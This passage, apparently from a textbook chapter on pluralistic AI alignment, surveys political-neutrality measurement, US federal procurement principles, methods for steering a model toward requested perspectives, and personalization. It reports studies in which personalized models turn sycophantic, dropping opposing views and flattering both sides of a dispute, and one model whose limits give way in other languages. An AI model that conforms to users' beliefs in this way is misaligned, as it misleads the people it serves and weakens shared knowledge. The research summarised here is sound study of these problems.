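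These scores don't contradict PARETO's finding that a later Claude model's default replies leaned liberal by 0.06, because the two tests measure different things. A model might write equally good essays for and against a car ban when users ask for them, and still lean toward the ban when somebody asks a neutral question. The scores also depend on which model grades the replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes grading 250 prompts again with GPT-5, which sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one reply, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest of these scores.

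### The US government's requirement

Companies now also have a commercial reason to prove that their models are neutral. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry it out. The models must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires accuracy, objectivity and an acknowledgment of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (Government Executive, 2025). Ideological neutrality requires that models not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

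Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal policies, and by May the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the principles to its own purchasing. The policies must give employees a way to report replies that break the principles, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix the problem, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The guidance expires in December 2027. It doesn't directly govern the assistants that companies offer to the public, but a company that sells one model to both agencies and the public may find it easier to train a single default.

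A ban on manipulation restricts how developers shape a reply, so it doesn't guarantee that readers on both sides will approve of the reply equally, nor does equal approval guarantee that developers followed the ban. The two federal principles can also conflict if an agency judges neutrality by approval. Suppose traffic counts show that a car ban would not increase congestion in nearby streets, but most opponents believe that it would. Opponents may disapprove of a reply that reports the counts accurately and approve of one that treats the question as open. Under the first principle, the assistant should report the counts.

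## Steering one model toward a requested perspective

If a shop owner preparing for a council meeting asks for the strongest case against the car ban, a good reply argues that side instead of giving a balanced view, because she chose the perspective herself. Such requests call for steerable pluralism. Steerable pluralism weakens the output claim, because a model that gives one reply to each request can still give different replies to different requests.

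### One set of parameters, many perspectives

The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay the same for every user. Only the text in front of the model changes. A language model predicts each word from everything before it, and it learned to do so on text by people who disagree with one another, so clues about who is writing affect its predictions. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compare this to Bayesian reasoning over many possible sources of text. If $k$ is a kind of writer and $c$ is the clues in the prompt, then

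$$P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

Suppose 60% of the writing about car bans in a model's training data supports them and 40% opposes them. A prompt then includes a sentence that opponents are four times as likely as supporters to write. The probability that the text comes from an opponent rises from 40% to $1.6/(1.6 + 0.6)$, or 73%, and the model's continuation becomes more likely to oppose the bans.

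The same idea offers a way around the training claim. A 60/40 label on replies A and B gives a new reward model only a weak push. But if the data also show which annotators favor the ban, the pair becomes two examples, one in which supporters all prefer A and one in which the remaining annotators all prefer B. Each example pushes at full strength, and they don't contradict each other because their inputs differ. The original push was weak because stored shares leave out who gave each label. This remedy works less well when members of a group disagree.

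### Instructions, profiles and examples

The simplest way to request a perspective is to describe it in the prompt. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) told models to answer as a person who strongly values, weakly values, or rejects a given principle. When the prompt gives only a label such as "shopkeeper", the model relies more on its own associations. A value profile is more specific. It describes in plain language what somebody cares about, and the user can read and correct it.

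Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model write value profiles from people's past ratings. They measured how much different kinds of information helped a second model predict those people's other ratings. Past ratings helped most. On four large datasets, profiles kept over 70% of that benefit. Demographic details usually added little, except on a survey of political opinions. Sorting people into two profiles kept 60% of the benefit for toxicity ratings and 51% for the political survey, so a few perspectives could serve many users on some topics. On hate speech and moral judgments, a few profiles captured much less.

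A developer can also put a group's past judgments directly into the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* tested how well three families of models used such examples before and after being trained to follow instructions. This training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The instruction-trained models could still use examples, but seemed harder to move away from their default answers.

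The researchers' remedy is to train a base model on many short sequences, each containing judgments from one source, often a single person. The model learns to predict each judgment from the earlier ones. On answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, a Gemma model trained this way was right 42.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% for Google's instruction-trained version. The models differed much more in the probability they gave to the person's real answer. Their average losses correspond to a typical probability of 26% for the first model and under 2% for the second. So one model can learn usefully from many people's conflicting judgments if it can see which ones came from the same source. But the method usually only matched the base model's accuracy, so it mostly avoided making the model worse. Google's version of Gemma was better at predicting which chatbot reply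 a person would prefer, with 44.6% against 38.6%.

Instructions give users less control over the balance between values. When Kim and colleagues requested five values at different strengths, the one marked as strongly held dominated the reply. Values they told the model to reject mostly weakened instead of reversing. A user who wants quiet streets to count three times as much as easy parking may therefore need a more exact method than written instructions.

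### Two weights and three replies

Adjustable weights give more exact control. Developers usually train one reward model for each objective and add up the scores using weights that sum to one (*Preference Orchestrator*, 2025). Users can then change the weights without retraining the assistant. The training data must record which reply is better on each objective, and an overall 60/40 label doesn't show this.

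For the car ban, suppose one reward model scores how well a reply serves people who want quiet streets, and another scores how well it serves people who want easy car access. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Quiet streets | Easy access | Total at 0.75 / 0.25 | Total at 0.5 / 0.5 | Total at 0.25 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for the ban) | 9 | 1 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| B (balanced) | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 |
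| C (against the ban) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 | **7** |

Reply A has the highest total when the weight on quiet streets is above 0.625, C when it is below 0.375, and B in between. The system can use these totals to choose replies by multiplying the fixed model's probability of writing each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the weighted total, as in the formula for the end point of RLHF. If the fixed model is equally likely to write any of the three replies and $\beta = 1$, the first user gets A 72% of the time, B 27% and C 1%. The third user gets A 1% of the time, B 27% and C 72%.

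Choosing by weighted total can also rule out a compromise. If B scored 4 on both objectives, it would lose under any weights, because either A or C always totals at least 5. B would still win under the worst-off rule, since A and C each score only 1 on one objective.

Real systems apply the weights to each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do this without training any reward models. Their system runs the same model with and without an instruction $c_k$, such as "use concise language", and scores each possible next token $y_i$ by how much more likely the instruction makes it. Up to a constant factor, the score is

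$$R_k = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, c_k)}{P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. The system also moves weight toward objectives that the reply has neglected, so it treats the user's weights as a starting point. With four objectives it needs six predictions for every token: one without instructions, one with all of them, and one for each.

On 945 requests with four preferences each, GPT-4o judged whether replies from Qwen3-8B met all four at least adequately. The replies did so 43% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the preferences, 70% when it listed them and 75% with MATO. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 34%, 66% and 73%. Most of the gain for both models came from listing the preferences in the prompt.

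### Directions inside the model

Developers can also steer a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They record the activations for replies that follow a value and for replies that violate it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, which the system adds to the activations while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

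Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Isolating one value is difficult. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built steering directions for 21 workplace values, such as integrity and innovation, and found that the ordinary method gave nearly the same direction for different values. Their cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The directions seemed to capture general obedience. The researchers then compared replies to prompts that listed all the relevant values with replies to prompts that left one out, which reduced the absolute similarity to between 0.09 and 0.45. The table shows how often replies followed every relevant value.

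| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Values listed in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Isolated directions | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The directions helped most when used with the prompt. But the best results used one combined direction for every scenario, so they are stronger evidence of better compliance in general than of control over a chosen perspective. The scores are also rough, since two human annotators agreed only weakly about which replies complied (kappa of 0.25). A similar method gave Kim and colleagues limited control over Qwen3-32B.

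Steering a model toward one value can also change how strongly it expresses others. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared steering directions with a psychological theory that arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. The best method's directions correlated with the theory at 0.51 in a base model and 0.33 in the instruction-trained version. Methods that matched the theory better also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. These side effects would help a model imitate a typical person who holds the value, but they could misrepresent a shop owner who opposes the car ban for less typical reasons.

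### Testing for faithfulness

A steered reply can change a great deal without becoming more faithful. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model's distance from independent human evidence before and after steering:

$$\Delta = D(\text{default}, \text{target}) - D(\text{steered}, \text{target})$$

A positive result means steering brought the model closer to the people it was meant to represent. When only two answers are possible, $D$ can be the difference between the shares who give one of them.

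Suppose 60% of shopkeepers oppose the car ban and the default model opposes it in 30% of samples, a distance of 0.30. One model, told to answer as a shopkeeper, opposes the ban 65% of the time, so its distance is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 0.25. Another opposes it 95% of the time. It moves nearly twice as far in the right direction but overshoots, so its distance is 0.35 and $\Delta$ is −0.05. Its answers caricature shopkeepers by implying that almost none of them support the ban. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing different wordings of the request and including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a faithful model should leave those answers largely unchanged.

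A model can have a positive $\Delta$ for every group and still erase the differences between them. If 45% of residents oppose the ban, a model that opposes it 52% of the time for both groups has a $\Delta$ of 0.22 for shopkeepers and 0.08 for residents. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure how well a model preserves differences between countries by dividing the simulated differences by the real ones. A score of 100% is right, a lower one indicates flattening and a higher one indicates caricature.

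In one study, four open models simulated answers to the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only a country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. With detailed personas, they were only 14% to 59%. The detailed personas still came closest to the real answers within countries in seven of eight comparisons, by one common measure of distance. The personas' details came from the same list for every country, which may explain some of the flattening. The percentages also ignore the direction of the differences, so a model that swapped two countries' answers could still score 100%.

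Flattening can happen within a group too. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that as models matched a culture better, their answers became less diverse and moved toward the majority's preferences. A model describing shopkeepers would then leave out a shop owner who supports the ban.

### Movement in current models

Kim and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of whether models respond to requested values. They put 500 questions to ten models, mostly from 2025, and steered them toward or away from 32 values. The researchers had already estimated how strongly a set of reference texts supported each value, and a judge model ranked the replies against those texts. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved most in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when the prompt asked them to reject values such as benevolence.

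These results measure how much models respond to a description. Kim and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, using US survey answers from 22 demographic groups. They built a value profile for each group from 5% of the data, then asked models to predict the group's most common answer to other questions.

| Model | Group named in the prompt | Value profile in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
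| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

Profiles helped on average, and for religious groups they raised Phi-4's accuracy from 44.5% to 57.4%. But they made GLM-4 less accurate for groups defined by region, education, ideology or political party. Predicting the most common answer is also a lenient test. A group that splits 60/40 counts the same as a unanimous one, so a model could score 100% while portraying every group as unanimous.

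Steering can also wear off. At the start of 100-turn conversations, Kim and colleagues told two models to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, and the models' answers gradually drifted back toward neutral. Repeating the request during the conversation might prevent this, but the researchers didn't test it.

### What users may not change

Resistance to steering is sometimes desirable. Kim and colleagues asked models to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them and must choose between a charity donation and a personal luxury. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the role. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, which sounds cooperative but doesn't express the requested view. With a refusal, users at least know that they haven't received what they asked for.

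A position paper at ICML 2026, *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, offers a principle for separating the two kinds of request. It distinguishes objectives that users may trade off from constraints that must stay fixed. Retraining a large model for every combination of preferences is infeasible, so it argues that control has to move from training to the time of use. Training would supply reusable representations of the objectives and safety limits, and each request would set the balance within those limits:

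$$\max_y \sum_k w_k R_k(y) \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ meeting every constraint}$$

Suppose a fourth reply argues for the car ban with invented traffic figures, and scores 10 for quiet streets and 1 for access. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25 it totals 7.75, which beats A. Treating accuracy as a constraint removes that reply before the system compares totals, so the user gets A, an honest argument for the ban. If accuracy were another weighted objective, a user could give it a low weight and receive the invented figures.

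Somebody still has to decide what belongs on each list. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, show why the deploying organization can't always make that decision. They estimated how an organization had weighed different facts in past decisions and put those weights into the prompt. They then measured how closely models' own weights matched the organization's, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. On German credit decisions, no model scored above 0.21.

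The old credit decisions gave applicants' sex and marital status about as much weight as how long they had held their job, and also gave weight to whether they were foreign workers. A perfectly steerable model would have reproduced this possible discrimination, so the credit result may not be a bad one, even though it looks like a failure of steering. The bank can choose how much weight to give income and savings, but the law may forbid it from using some of the other facts at all.

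Limits must also hold however a user phrases the request. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested persona prompts that ranged from defending individual rights to favoring government power. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in English, but its answers varied much more with the persona in Romanian and Chinese, so a user could get around a limit like that by switching languages.

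### Who chooses when nobody asks

Steering answers the output claim for people who state a perspective. Developers can also use a split in the labels to learn which perspectives to offer, as long as they know who gave each label. But steering only passes the choice of perspective to someone else, who may not be the user. For example, a delivery company could set its assistant's weights to favor easy access, and a customer who asked about the car ban would get reply C with no sign that anyone had chosen a side.

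Many users will type only the question, so the weights also need default values. Equal weights may not be neutral, because Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weighting depends on how developers divide up the components. In the example, equal weights select the balanced reply. Suppose the developer adds a third reward, for clean air, and each reply scores the same on it as on quiet streets. With a third of the weight on each reward, A averages 6.3, B 6 and C 3.7. The default changes from the balanced reply to the one arguing for the ban, although no user's opinion has changed.

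## Adapting the reply to each user

People who type only a question have often revealed something about themselves in earlier conversations or by choosing one reply over another. Personalization uses this information to fit the reply to the user, who then doesn't have to set weights or describe a perspective. A model that can tell which side of a 60/40 split a user is on doesn't need to pick one side for everybody.

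### From past choices to a reply

An early method shows the steps clearly. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from a population in which some users like detailed replies and others like concise ones. Pooling these users' choices would serve neither group well, so the method gives each user a profile:

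1. An encoder, which is a neural network, reads several comparisons by the same person and turns them into a profile $z$, a short list of numbers.
2. The reward model reads the profile along with the reply, so the same reply can score high for one user and low for another.
3. The assistant also takes the profile as an input. Training rewards it for replies that score well under that profile.

The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that each score now depends on the profile as well as the reply. Nobody tells the encoder what the numbers in a profile should mean. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make this quantity as large as possible:

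$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the model's distribution over profiles before it receives any of the person's choices, and $q$ is its distribution afterward. The first term favors profiles that explain those choices. The second measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$ and discourages profiles more specific than the evidence supports.

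A simplified case with only two types of user shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 60% of users prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, and everyone picks their preferred length 80% of the time. A complete stranger will then choose the longer reply 44% of the time. If a user picks the longer reply three times in a row, the probability that this person prefers long replies is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8^3}{0.4 \times 0.8^3 + 0.6 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.98$$

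and the predicted chance of choosing the longer reply next time rises from 44% to 79%.

The calculation works only if the same person made all three choices, so a table of shares can't be used to train the encoder. Poddar and colleagues point out that the only extra data their method needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and that developers can get this easily when annotators label comparisons in batches.

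Comparisons also don't fix the scale of the scores. The learned scores might range from 0 to 1 for one user and from 0 to 100 for another, and an assistant trained on both would learn mostly from the second. Poddar and colleagues keep the scores within a common range by basing them on a classifier that compares pairs of replies. They also use the uncertainty in a user's profile to decide which comparison to show that user next. For example, a choice between two replies of very different lengths would reveal more about whether the user prefers short replies than a choice between two of the same length.

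Their reward models predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods on language tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the disagreements in that work were artificial, because the researchers chose which features users disagreed about and how often. The result shows that an encoder can recover known kinds of difference, which is easier than discovering what divides real people.

### How much a few examples can reveal

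More recent methods need little data from each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) needs three past choices per user. A language model uses them to write an analysis of the user's preferences before it scores a reply, which makes the method slower than a reward model that only outputs a number. *EXACT* (2026) picks attributes that fit a user's past choices and puts those most relevant to the new request into the prompt. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on half the users and then adapts to the other half, using 50 comparisons per new user in one of its two datasets.

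It is harder to tell how well these methods work for real people, because few datasets follow the same person for long. Many studies rely on PRISM, which *PRISM-X* (2026) describes in detail. PRISM's 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first completed a survey and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models at a time. *PEARL* (2026), which studies preferences that partly change over time, calls PRISM the only public dataset that combines lasting user IDs, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate replies.

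Even PRISM has only about 19.5 comparisons per user. If a researcher keeps ten of them for testing and a method gets 60% right, the standard error for that user is about 15 percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish a good profile from a useless one. Averaging over many users gives a more precise estimate. *P-GenRM* used 720 users from PRISM, but *EXACT* sampled only ten. Results also depend on which items are tested. *PEARL* kept only the 18.5% of interactions that had four candidate replies and clearly different ratings, so its results describe choices that people found fairly easy.

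Other common benchmarks have no real users. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two define each user by the quality that user cares about in a reply, and a third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. A simulated user follows the same rule on every topic, but a real person may want a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a diagnosis. Three choices about recipes would then be misleading about the length that person wants for a diagnosis.

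Good predictions for individuals wouldn't show that a model represents a population, either. If a method is right 80% of the time for 90 users and 40% of the time for the other ten, its average is 76%, even though it is usually wrong for those ten. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat personalization as related to pluralistic alignment but not as a form of it. A model can also match a population's overall split while misjudging every group in it.

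A deeper difference is that personalization can keep users from seeing opposing arguments, even when it predicts their preferences correctly. If a personalized assistant gave each of the hundred annotators their favorite reply about the car ban, sixty would read only the case for a ban and forty would read the balanced reply.

### How deployed assistants personalize

Commercial assistants have mostly used simpler methods than a learned profile. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe instructions that a user writes once and the system adds to every conversation. They also describe the memory that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in early 2024, which keeps personal details from earlier chats. Models can now read prompts long enough to include a user's entire profile along with the question. Some companion apps, such as Replika and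 Character.AI, go further and let users shape the personality they talk to.

All of these arrangements can keep the model's parameters the same for everybody, as when a user requests a perspective. But unlike in that case, the user may not know what the system has stored or how it affects a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues note that inferring traits from behavior makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely. Asking users for explicit ratings is more open but takes effort, mostly from people whose preferences differ most from the default.

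### Style, values and facts

Much personalization is hard to object to. Length was the most common cause of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, and more than 75% involved matters such as length, technical level or an unclear request. One of their prompts asks what "Schrödinger's cat" means. A physics student and a curious teenager need different explanations, and giving each the right one misleads neither. The car ban raises several kinds of difference at once:

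| Difference between users | On the car ban | What an assistant can reasonably adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Style | One user wants three sentences and another wants detail | Length, format and technical level |
| Circumstances | One user drives because of a disability | Which practical details to include, such as exemptions |
| Values | One user cares most about quiet and another about trade | Which considerations to discuss first |
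| Beliefs about facts | One user thinks a ban would increase traffic nearby | How to explain the evidence, but not what it shows |

The third row is the most difficult. Starting with the considerations a user cares about makes a reply more relevant, but leaving out all the others turns the reply into advocacy the user didn't request. Adapting style can also affect content. Models fit fewer arguments into shorter replies, so a user who always gets brief answers will tend to see fewer views.

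### What happens when a model knows the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to conform to a user's beliefs or flatter the user, and personalization gives the model more to conform to. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the range of views in a reply. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions and groups similar ones to list the views in each thread.

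The researchers then asked models to give a set number of plausible opinions, such as ten, on the same question in one reply. They used a language model to identify which views from the thread each reply expressed. When the prompt also revealed the user's own belief, the replies covered fewer of the views, and coverage fell most for views opposed to the user's. The prompt explicitly asked for several opinions, so the omission couldn't be justified by assuming that the user wanted only one side.

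The models also judged public opinion less accurately after a user revealed a belief. In one test, GPT-4.1 saw two opinions from a thread about a personal dispute and had to pick the one with more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time after the user had stated a belief. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over chance.

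These measurements are imperfect. The judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 checked pairs, and its mistakes were mostly counting a related but different opinion as a match. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, so the comparisons still hold. Reddit users also don't represent the general public. The models read a plain statement of belief, whereas a real profile might contain only hints of one.

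In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested profiles that didn't state an opinion on the topic. They created 500 personas with random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality, and added one to each request without telling the model how to use it. GPT-4o-mini then compared the reply with one written without a persona. The table gives averages over nine models. A figure of 50% means the persona made no difference.

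| Setting | Behavior | How often the persona's reply showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Hedging or deference | 70.0% |
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Moral judgment | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgment | Hedging or deference | 68.3% |
| Moral judgment | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% |
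| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

The models became warmer and less direct in both advisory settings. But they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, and they assigned blame about as before in moral disputes. They seemed to become less independent only in the debates. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, because an adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner treats them as a reason to find common ground.

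The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the debates differed from the advice in topic and in the behavior the judge measured, as well as in the model's role. Openness isn't always a fault, since a model can acknowledge a good point without giving up its position.

Another test had two copies of Qwen3-235B argue for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other attacking it, to see whether the defender would give up its position. The defender changed sides more often as the rounds went on. Reversals didn't increase significantly when the defender knew the challenger's persona, but they did when the challenger argued from personal experience. The same happened when the model had to defend a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against a wish for harder workouts now. So the profile alone seems less dangerous than a user who keeps arguing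 from personal experience.

But even a little information changed the tone of a reply. When the user disagreed with Qwen3-235B, the judge found the personalized reply more open 83.5% of the time if the model had received only demographic details, compared with 50.0% for a neutral text. On factual questions with a right answer, personas had no systematic effect, but pushback from the user made the answers worse. All the users in the study were simulated, and real users might take warmth and hedging as agreement even when the model had kept its position. The accumulated context of a long conversation can also lead a model to mirror the user's views, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026).

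Training can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test in which a model hears the same dispute twice, once from each party. A sycophantic model assures both that they did nothing wrong. The model trained with pluralistic preference optimization did this least often, and it was about as likely to blame both parties as to clear both, so it hadn't simply become harsher. The researchers tuned the method's settings using the rate at which humans endorse people's actions, which probably helped on the tests that measure that rate. The two-sided test is still a good check for any personalized assistant, since neither party could notice the contradiction alone.

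### Shared knowledge and monoculture

Personalization lets one model serve people who disagree, but the fragmentation objection then applies to society as a whole. Suppose that before a council meeting, the model gives supporters of the car ban only the case for it and opponents only the case against it. Even if both replies were accurate, the two sides would arrive without knowing each other's reasons, and each might overestimate its own support. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which social media feedback loops led people to overestimate support for their own views. An assistant could make this error worse if it judges popularity less accurately once it knows a user's belief.

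Private replies are also harder to correct. If everyone gets a reply with a false claim about traffic, people who dislike its conclusion have a reason to check the claim. A personalized reply with the same claim goes mainly to people inclined to believe it.

For reasons like these, Stray and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, prefer one source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources trusted by hostile groups. They claim that society needs some models that are both widely used and broadly trusted. They don't want every AI to be neutral, and accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy.

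It is uncertain how much personalized assistants harm shared knowledge. Kirk and colleagues infer the risk of polarization largely from research on social media, search engines and news. Unlike a news feed, an assistant can patiently explain the other side when a user asks, which could help, but its replies are private and written for one person, which could hurt.

The main objection to the argument is that giving everybody a single answer creates a monoculture. Kirk and colleagues describe how a few developers write the guidelines for feedback that typically comes from fewer than 100 people, while the result reaches hundreds of millions. They cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that favored Western and American references when asked what a wedding looks like. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries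 and found that their preferences varied substantially more than models' replies did.

This is a strong objection to a default that presents one culture's habits as universal. It is weaker against a shared reply that contains several views, because everyone who reads it can learn that people disagree. Separate replies can vary across users and still show each user only the one view that suits them.

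The two concerns also conflict less than they seem to. Kirk and colleagues observe that an assistant can adapt to a user's culture and still present several viewpoints. It could explain the car ban to a shop owner by talking about deliveries and to a parent by talking about the walk to school, while giving both the same traffic figures and the same four positions. A developer could test this by asking the same question under many user profiles and checking that the facts and the list of views don't change.

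### Bounds on personalization

Somebody still has to decide what may vary between users. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which no lower tier may override a higher one:

| Who decides | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | What no assistant may produce for anyone | Incitement to genocide |
| Companies and developer communities | What their own models may adapt, within the law | Whether a model may take on far-left or far-right values |
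| Users | Everything that remains | Reading level, style and what the assistant remembers |

The tiers work well for easy cases. Few people would object to letting users choose the reading level, or to a law against incitement that no personal setting can switch off. The tiers resemble the distinction between objectives that users may trade off and constraints that stay fixed, but they also specify who is responsible for each.

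Political questions such as the car ban fall mostly into the middle tier. Kirk and colleagues expect companies to set different limits there, based on business ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. One company might let its assistant adopt a user's politics, while another might permit only centrist positions. Commercial pressure could favor the more permissive choice, since personalization may help a company stand out and agreeable replies may keep users coming back. Kirk and colleagues caution that users may not endorse on reflection what they choose in the moment. Under this scheme, the company that runs an assistant decides whether it may argue for the car ban to one neighbor and against it to the next.
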